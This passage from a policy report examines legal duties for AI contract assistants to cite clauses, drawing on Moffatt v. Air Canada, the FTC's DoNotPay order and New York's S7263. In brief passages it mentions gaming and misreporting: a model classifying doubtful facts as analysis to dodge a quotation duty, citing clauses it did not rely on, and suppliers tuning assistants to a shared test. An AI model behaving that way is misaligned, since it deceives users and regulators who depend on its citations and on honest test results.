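Roberts points to a precedent in New York's Commercial Division, the part of the state's trial court that handles business disputes. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, signed in September 2020, encourages lawyers to include links to decisions and statutes and allows judges to require them. It also requires links to documents already on the court's electronic filing system, unless lawyers certify that they can't add them without undue burden.

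The mandatory part matters more for contracts. If the gym sued a member and filed the contract as an exhibit, a lawyer who cited clause 7.1 in an electronic brief would have to link to that exhibit. The link would lead to the document, not the clause, so the judge would still need the clause number.

In Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases*, Tyler Maulsby, a legal ethics specialist who represented one of the *Mata* lawyers, objects to compulsory links, warning that AI can invent a web address as easily as a case. He adds that most leading legal AI tools already supply links, that some lawyers don't open them, and that he expects the work to fall hardest on small firms. Daniel Ho of Stanford supports the idea in principle, but says many links would lead to expensive databases that some lawyers can't open. Charlotin is in favour because the extra step should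 catch obvious errors before they reach a court.

The invented web address is the least serious of these problems, since software can test whether a link leads to a real page on an approved site. The burden on small firms is a better objection, because many of the lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample of faulty filings practised alone, and the rule would be hardest on the lawyers it most needs to reach. eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* also points out that exempting people without lawyers leaves much of the problem unsolved.

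No court appears to have adopted either proposal by early December 2026. Law360 reported in the spring that the Hyperlink Rule had not been formally implemented. eDiscovery Today repeated a claim that Illinois would be the first state to adopt it, but there is no sign that Illinois has done so. The Illinois Supreme Court guidance that Walter describes instead discourages judges from demanding that lawyers disclose their use of AI. The 2020 order lets individual judges in New York's Commercial Division require links to authorities, and some may have done so.

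### When a company's chatbot gets its own terms wrong

Outside court, nobody signs a chatbot's answer, but a customer who loses money because of it can still sue. Jake Moffatt did so in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) after the airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer.

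Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected this argument. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

The chatbot's link to the correct policy did not help the airline either. When Moffatt first complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Rivers wrote that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. So a company can't assume that a link to the right terms will excuse a wrong summary of them.

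Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. At that fare, the two flights would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges. The tribunal awarded the difference plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

If the gym's own chatbot told a member that they could cancel at any time, and the gym then billed them £600, the same reasoning could help the member challenge the bill. Rivers described the standard as taking reasonable care that statements are "accurate and not misleading", and "not misleading" could cover an answer that quotes clause 7.1 exactly but leaves out clause 7.4. But the chatbot's answer in *Moffatt* was wrong, so Rivers did not have to consider an omission. His decision is also a Canadian small-claims ruling that other courts need not follow.

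The outcome would be less clear if the member had pasted the contract into a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The gym would not have made the statement, so the member would have to show that the assistant's supplier owed them a duty of care, an issue *Moffatt* doesn't address.

### DoNotPay and the promise of a robot lawyer

Advertising law applies more directly to suppliers of AI legal assistants. DoNotPay sold a subscription service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, accused the company of deceiving customers. According to the FTC (2025), DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features.

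ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support this. The FTC's summary of the proposed order describes a wider restriction that covers claims to substitute for any professional service.

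The order requires evidence about the product as a whole, such as test results, and not a source for each answer. A company that made no such promise could sell uncited legal answers without breaching a similar order. A supplier that advertises its contract assistant as providing "lawyer-quality contract review" should have lawyers test it first. A high rate of verbatim quotations would be poor evidence for that claim.

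### New York's Senate Bill S7263

The first version of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill known as S7263, would have prohibited a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. The bill covered law, medicine and several other licensed professions. Anyone harmed could have sued for their losses, and could also have recovered legal fees if the violation was wilful. A company could not have escaped liability merely by telling users they were talking to a machine.

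Roberts criticised this version in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The bill's title referred to impersonating professionals, but a chatbot could break the rule without claiming to be a lawyer. Roberts expected suppliers to disable anything that resembled legal help, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. In *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the law firm Perkins Coie also thought companies might restrict or abandon chatbots that give legal information.

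The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, answered that people could still get general information and advice from chatbots, which would only have to avoid presenting themselves as licensed professionals (*NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). That may have been her intention, but the bill's text did not include that limit. An assistant that told a gym member how clause 7.4 affected what they owed might have been giving substantive legal advice, even if the answer was correct and cited every relevant clause.

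The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, and the new text is much closer to her description. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prohibit an operator from knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, but telling users that the chatbot is not human would still be no defence. The amendment removes private lawsuits and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

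These changes address most of the criticism that the bill would block useful help. Some uncertainty remains because the text does not define "impersonate". Courts would also still have to imagine that a person had done what the chatbot did, which Roberts considered unworkable. The amendment also drops much of what the first version offered people who receive bad advice. For example, a contract assistant that never claims to be a lawyer could tell the gym member that leaving costs nothing, without citing anything, and still comply with the amended bill.

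S7263 had not become law by early December 2026, as far as public records show. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its last action as the Senate's return of the bill to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The matching Assembly bill was awaiting a final vote. Lawmakers adjourned that week, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January. New York enacted a different chatbot law on 28 October. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it restricts how companion chatbots behave towards users under 18, so it has little to do with contract advice.

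### Duties in the EU and the UK

From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires chatbots and virtual assistants to tell users that they are dealing with AI (PPC Land, 2026). A gym's chatbot in France could give this notice and still quote only clause 7.1. The notice may make some users more careful, but it doesn't help them find the clause the chatbot left out.

British law demands more of an answer's content when a firm explains its own terms. Under the CMA's guidance on AI agents, a refund agent should reflect the customer's statutory rights as well as the firm's own policy. In English law, a half-truth can also be a misrepresentation. An English gym therefore has good reason to make its chatbot mention the exit charge and the member's right to challenge it. The gym can decide how the chatbot does this, and a complete and correct answer without a citation would seem to satisfy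 the rules.

The law is less settled for a supplier that explains somebody else's contract. In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales published a discussion paper about "liability gaps", where an autonomous AI system causes harm but no person or company is legally responsible. Harm caused by an assistant misreading a tenant's lease might fall into such a gap, although the tenant may well have a claim under consumer law or their agreement with the supplier.

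EU and British consumer law includes many more rules than these examples. Insurance, credit and other regulated products have their own rules on what a firm must explain to a customer, and one of those could require the firm to identify the source of its explanation.

### How close existing law comes to a clause citation

Of these rules, New York's Commercial Division order comes closest to a citation requirement for contracts, because it requires lawyers to link to the document. But it applies only to court papers and only after the contract has been filed, and the link need only point to the document as a whole. The other rules require accuracy or disclosure, or impose liability. They don't require citations, and a business could break them even if it cited a source for every sentence.

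Liability also tends to apply late, because the gym member can complain about a wrong answer only after discovering it, probably when the bill comes. Few people will go to court over £600, and those who do would have to prove what the assistant told them. Moffatt could because he had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, but many customers would not think to take one. Storing the answer with the clauses it cited and the version of the contract it used would give both sides better evidence.

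## What could a citation requirement say, and what are the arguments for and against it?

A citation requirement could range from a label on unsourced statements to a duty to show every clause that changes the answer. The weaker versions are easy to enforce, but the gym assistant's answer, "You can cancel at any time on 30 days' notice", would satisfy them. The stronger versions need lawyers to test them and still can't cover everything people want to know about a contract.

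### Who has asked for sources

No regulator, professional body or consumer group appears to have proposed a clause citation for every claim about a contract. The Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026), a review of 234 documents from eight jurisdictions, found that traceability requirements were "entirely absent" for consumer-facing legal AI. (Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system produced an answer.)

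A few proposals come close to requiring AI contract advice to cite the clauses it relies on. The Legal Services Consumer Panel suggested that regulators help providers make the data behind their algorithms "traceable and auditable", according to Legal Futures' *Consumer panel urges regulators to act on lawtech*. One legal technology company told the Legal Services Board's reviewers that tools should have to base their answers on trusted legal sources instead of the open web. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* proposes requiring tools for courts and universities to include an index linking their output to verified law reports.

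Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) that providers should have a broader duty to reduce "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain subtle errors or misleading references. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this duty would include building fact checking and confidence scores into a model's output.

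A model's own confidence score is a poor substitute for a source. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three assistants on 60 problems in Indian contract law. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and it answered 19 of the 60 problems wrongly with a confidence of at least 9. The instructions called for a definitive verdict from a senior judge, which may have encouraged overconfidence.

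Other groups care more about the result than the method. The public panel members whom Keating and Gosling consulted had five firm demands, none of which was for citations: a minimum guarantee of accuracy, consent before the tool takes important action, human oversight, redress for harm, and protection of personal data. The Law Society's *AI and lawtech* calls in general terms for consumer-facing legal technology to protect consumers and preserve the standards of legal advice. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law published by three American advocacy groups, is based largely on liability and disclosure.

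### Five possible duties

The duties in this table are illustrations, not drafts from any legislature.

| Duty | Who it binds | How to test compliance | Citation questions it answers | Main cost | The gym assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label every claim that has no source | Suppliers of any assistant that discusses contracts | Software looks for a link or label on each claim | Existence, if the software also opens the links | Splitting answers into claims | Passes |
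| Give a verbatim quotation and clause number for every claim about the contract | Suppliers of assistants that have the contract | Software compares quotations with a stored copy | Existence and exact wording | Longer answers, stored contracts | Passes |
| Meet a tested rate of support | The same suppliers, before release and after major updates | Lawyers judge a sample of claims | Support, on average | Lawyers' time | Counts as a success |
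| Quote, list the clauses searched, and show any that qualify the answer | The same suppliers | Software checks the list; lawyers mark qualifying clauses in test contracts | Existence, exact wording and completeness within the contract | A second search, lawyers' time, the longest answers | Fails |
| No citation duty, only liability for wrong advice | Whoever is legally responsible for the advice | A court decides after somebody complains | None in advance | Legal fees, often for the person harmed | No test in advance, but a claim is possible |

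Labels would be most useful for details the assistant has added, such as an instruction to email the front desk, and would be more informative if they included a reason. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) sets out a format for recording the evidence behind AI answers. It requires a system that cannot produce a measurement to record why, instead of filling in a default. A contract assistant could similarly distinguish "no source: order form not supplied" from "no source: general advice". However, a cautious supplier might label nearly everything, and readers would stop noticing the labels.

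Such labels apply to individual claims, unlike the disclosure in H.R. 7757, a bill before the US Congress. IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human* reports that the bill would require chatbots to identify themselves as machines and bar them from falsely claiming a professional licence.

The quotation duty would most naturally fall on the firm that controls what appears on the screen. The first version of New York's S7263 was similar, according to Perkins Coie: it covered companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot, but not developers that merely license the technology. If a member pastes the contract into ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and operator. If the member asks a question without supplying the contract, the assistant has nothing to quote, so the duty would have to require it to ask for the document or state that its answer is general.

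A tested rate of support needs a large sample. Suppose the required rate is 90%. The usual margin of error for a measured rate p on n claims is

```
margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)
```

With 200 claims and a measured rate of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With 1,000 claims, the margin falls to about two points. The real margins would be wider, because claims from the same answer tend to pass or fail together. If a lawyer needs three minutes per claim, checking 1,000 claims takes 50 hours, and the lawyer would have to start again after a major update to the model.

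Support is at least easier to define than accuracy. Keating and Gosling rate the gap between the accuracy the public expects and what is feasible as high, partly because legal reasoning involves interpretation. But a supplier could meet a support target with answers like the gym assistant's.

The Legal Services Board's review reports that consumer advocates want certification before release for tools that give personal guidance in a particular area of law, while providers warn that the delay and cost would keep useful tools from the people who need them.

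The gym assistant's answer would break only the disclosure duty, and it is uncertain whether software could reliably comply with that duty. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for answering questions about AI legislation and also tests its search on 776 questions about 72 contracts and privacy policies. On average, the top 15 passages included 99.1% of the text that the test's creators had marked as relevant. That is very good, but the questions did not specifically test for clauses that undercut an answer. Recall was 83.0% on a separate set of 360 questions about legislation, many of which required the system to find the right documents first. Software would face a similar difficulty if a gym stored its order forms separately from its standard terms.

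The answer that gives the £600 charge would satisfy the disclosure duty, although the charge is probably unenforceable. To prevent this, the duty would also have to cover rules outside the contract. Which? found a real example of the problem when it put 40 consumer questions to each of six AI tools, including one about poor broadband speeds. TechRound reports that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews all failed to mention that customers can leave without a penalty only if their provider has signed up to a voluntary code run by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Meta AI and AI Overviews gave the impression that anyone could leave for free. Like the gym assistant, the tools left out a condition, but this one is in a code that a customer's contract may never mention.

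### How far liability alone would go

English law already allows some claims over wrong answers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on the subject in July 2026. The statement is guidance and does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, a company may be liable for negligent misstatement if it adopted, authorised or held out the AI's output. The law firm Freshfields adds that liability is more likely when a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it, which fits the gym's own assistant.

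A claim against the supplier of a general assistant would be harder. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. A member could argue that a wrong answer about a pasted contract is foreseeable, but they would still have to prove fault, because the UK's strict product liability rules mostly exclude standalone software.

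The *People-First Chatbot Bill* would remove that obstacle. It treats chatbots as products and makes anyone who provides one liable for injury it causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. But the bill's definitions do not cover "injury", so it is unclear whether an unexpected gym charge would count.

Proving a loss could be hard too. If the answer had been accurate, the member might have stayed and paid the same £600 in monthly fees. On that view, the member lost 15 months' use of the gym because of the wrong answer, which is worth little to someone who wanted to leave. If the answer came from the gym's own chatbot, the member would do better to argue that the gym can't collect the charge. Liability may therefore give suppliers only a weak reason to prevent this kind of mistake.

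### Which sentences a clause can support

Answers about contracts mix several kinds of statement. These samples are invented:

| Sentence | Kind of statement | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Under clause 7.1, you can cancel on 30 days' notice." | The text | Clause 7.1 |
| "Your order form sets a minimum term of 24 months." | The text | The order form |
| "An unfair term does not bind a consumer." | The law | Section 62 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 |
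| "The gym will probably drop the charge if you complain." | A prediction | Records of earlier complaints, if anyone has them |
| "Send your notice by email and keep a copy." | Practical advice | A clause on how to give notice may help, but cannot show that the advice is wise |

Only statements about what the contract contains can always be tied to a clause. To support a statement that the contract has no clause on a subject, the assistant needs to list what it searched. The instructions for AI-Voyager tell the model not to infer that a bill lacks a safeguard just because the retrieved passages omit it.

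Statements about the law can have citations, but they often need more than one. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes a hierarchy of sources. A lawyer starts with the wording of a provision, considers what the legislature intended, checks whether the text changed on its way through Parliament, and then decides how much weight to give court decisions and legal literature. The statement "Clause 7.4 does not bind you" would need support from the 2015 Act, the Ashbourne ruling and the facts of this membership, and it would still be a judgement.

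Some sentences belong to two kinds at once. "You owe the gym £600" looks like arithmetic from the order form, but it also assumes that clause 7.4 is enforceable. Adding "Under clause 7.1" to "You can cancel at any time" turns a statement about the member's legal position into one about the text. A supplier could satisfy a quotation duty by adding a phrase like this to every such statement, and the member would be no better informed.

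AI-Voyager shows how software might sort claims. Its model marks each claim in a discussion as fact, analysis or proposal. A separate request to the same model checks factual claims against the cited passages, including whether numbers, dates and exceptions match, and the software drops claims that remain unsupported. Gaikwad and colleagues state that the checks "do not establish legal correctness". If a legal duty required quotations for facts but not for analysis, a supplier would also have a reason to let its model classify doubtful facts as analysis. A regulator would therefore have to test the sorting as well as the citations.

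### Arguments for a duty

The simplest argument for requiring citations is that they make an answer easier to check, since reading clause 7.1 takes seconds. Ozturk and Aydiner, who work for the organisation that develops a system based on their model, point out that institutions have procedures for catching errors, while a person relying on an AI answer about a contract usually has none. But readers seldom open sources, and *Through the AI-Looking Glass and What Consumers Find There* argues that the average consumer is less discerning about them than a trained lawyer. Easier checking would probably help advice charities, complaint handlers and regulators more than the person asking.

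Those bodies could also use citations for audits. With the quoted clauses and the contract on file, a regulator could check hundreds of answers without first working out which clauses each one relied on. But Ozturk and Aydiner observe that a record can be complete and unaltered even when the answer it describes is wrong.

Keeping records also creates a privacy problem. One provider in the Legal Services Board's review stores no data and requires no login, because people ask about very private matters. A duty to keep every contract and answer would remove that protection. Giving users a downloadable copy instead would avoid much of this problem, but regulators would then see only the answers that users chose to send them.

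A copy of the answer would also help in a dispute. The law firm A&O Shearman expects evidence and causation to be central to disputes about AI. But a supplier could use the citation against the member, by arguing that anyone given a link to the contract should have read on to clause 7.4. Freshfields notes that courts may reduce damages when claimants contributed to their own loss, particularly in a commercial context. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a similar argument about Air Canada's link, and a citation rule could settle the point by stating that a link does not transfer responsibility to the reader.

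Finally, a citation requirement should reduce made-up quotations, because software can block a quotation that is not in the contract. Checking can also improve the answer. In AI-Voyager, a failed check can trigger another search, and when the researchers switched checking off, recall on the legislation questions fell from 83.0% to 76.5%. This is good evidence for checking while the assistant is still working, but recall measures the passages found, not whether the final answers were right.

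### Arguments against a duty

The most serious objection is that citations could give readers false assurance. Some of the 24 participants in the AI-Voyager study trusted answers more because they had citations, and one described citations as a way to verify the sources, then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." A legal requirement could make this worse if suppliers advertised their answers as compliant. A regulator could forbid suppliers from using the word "verified" when they have only matched the text, but it would be hard to stop readers from assuming that the answer had been verified. The disclosure duty addresses this objection better than the quotation duty because it shows readers the qualifying clause.

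A model may also cite a clause it did not rely on, simply because the rule requires a citation. Ozturk and Aydiner cite research by Wallat and colleagues, who found that up to 57% of citations in their tests did not reflect what the model had relied on. This is less of a problem for a gym member than it sounds, because a clause that supports the answer is useful even if the model did not rely on it. A regulator could still test for reliance by changing a term in the contract and checking whether the answer changes with it. Ozturk and Aydiner ran a similar test on their own system, and the answer followed the altered source in all five cases. That result is encouraging, but five cases are far too few to be conclusive.

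Citations also make answers longer. An accurate one-sentence answer to the gym member takes about 30 words. Quoting clauses 7.1, 7.4 and 14.2 and the order form adds more than 50. The assistant could put the quotations behind links, but then fewer people would read them. A reasonable compromise would be to show clause 7.4, which contains the charge, and put the rest behind links.

People without lawyers could lose help altogether. If every sentence had to cite a clause, suppliers would be safest deleting any sentence that couldn't, such as a suggestion to ask whether the £600 is fair. That suggestion could be the most valuable sentence in the answer for this member. A rule that required quotations only for claims about the contract's text, and allowed everything else with a label, would remove most of this incentive.

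Several people interviewed by the Legal Services Board's reviewers said that an AI tool should be compared with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. According to the review, 32% of adults with a legal problem in England and Wales get no professional help, or get it late or inadequately. The argument is strong, but a wrong answer can be worse than no help. A member with no assistant might have stayed until the minimum term ended, while the one who trusted clause 7.1 gets a demand for £600.

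In Keating and Gosling's survey of 1,000 people, 47% thought a strict minimum standard would protect users and 28% thought it would limit innovation and affordable tools. Among respondents from ethnic minorities, more expected it to limit innovation and affordable tools (45%) than to protect users (33%). The question was about standards in general, so the answers show little about people's views on citation requirements.

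The cost would fall more heavily on small suppliers. At an assumed £200 an hour, the 50 hours of legal review in the earlier example would cost £10,000 per update. That is £10 per customer for a firm with 1,000 subscribers, but a penny per customer for a firm with a million. Keating and Gosling warn that extra protections may lead to fewer or more expensive tools. A regulator could spare small firms much of this expense by paying for a shared set of test contracts and expert answers, but suppliers might then tune their assistants to the test. Exempting small firms would be simpler, but a wrong answer from a small firm costs the gym member just as much.

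Interviewees told the reviewers that detailed technical standards might be obsolete before publication, and that strict British rules could drive companies abroad. Obsolescence is a stronger objection to a fixed support rate, which better models may soon meet too easily, than to a verbatim quotation requirement, because software can check quotations in the same way whatever model wrote the answer. Enforcement is a harder problem. One interviewee expected large AI companies to treat penalties as an ordinary business cost, and they could do so with a citation duty as with any other rule.
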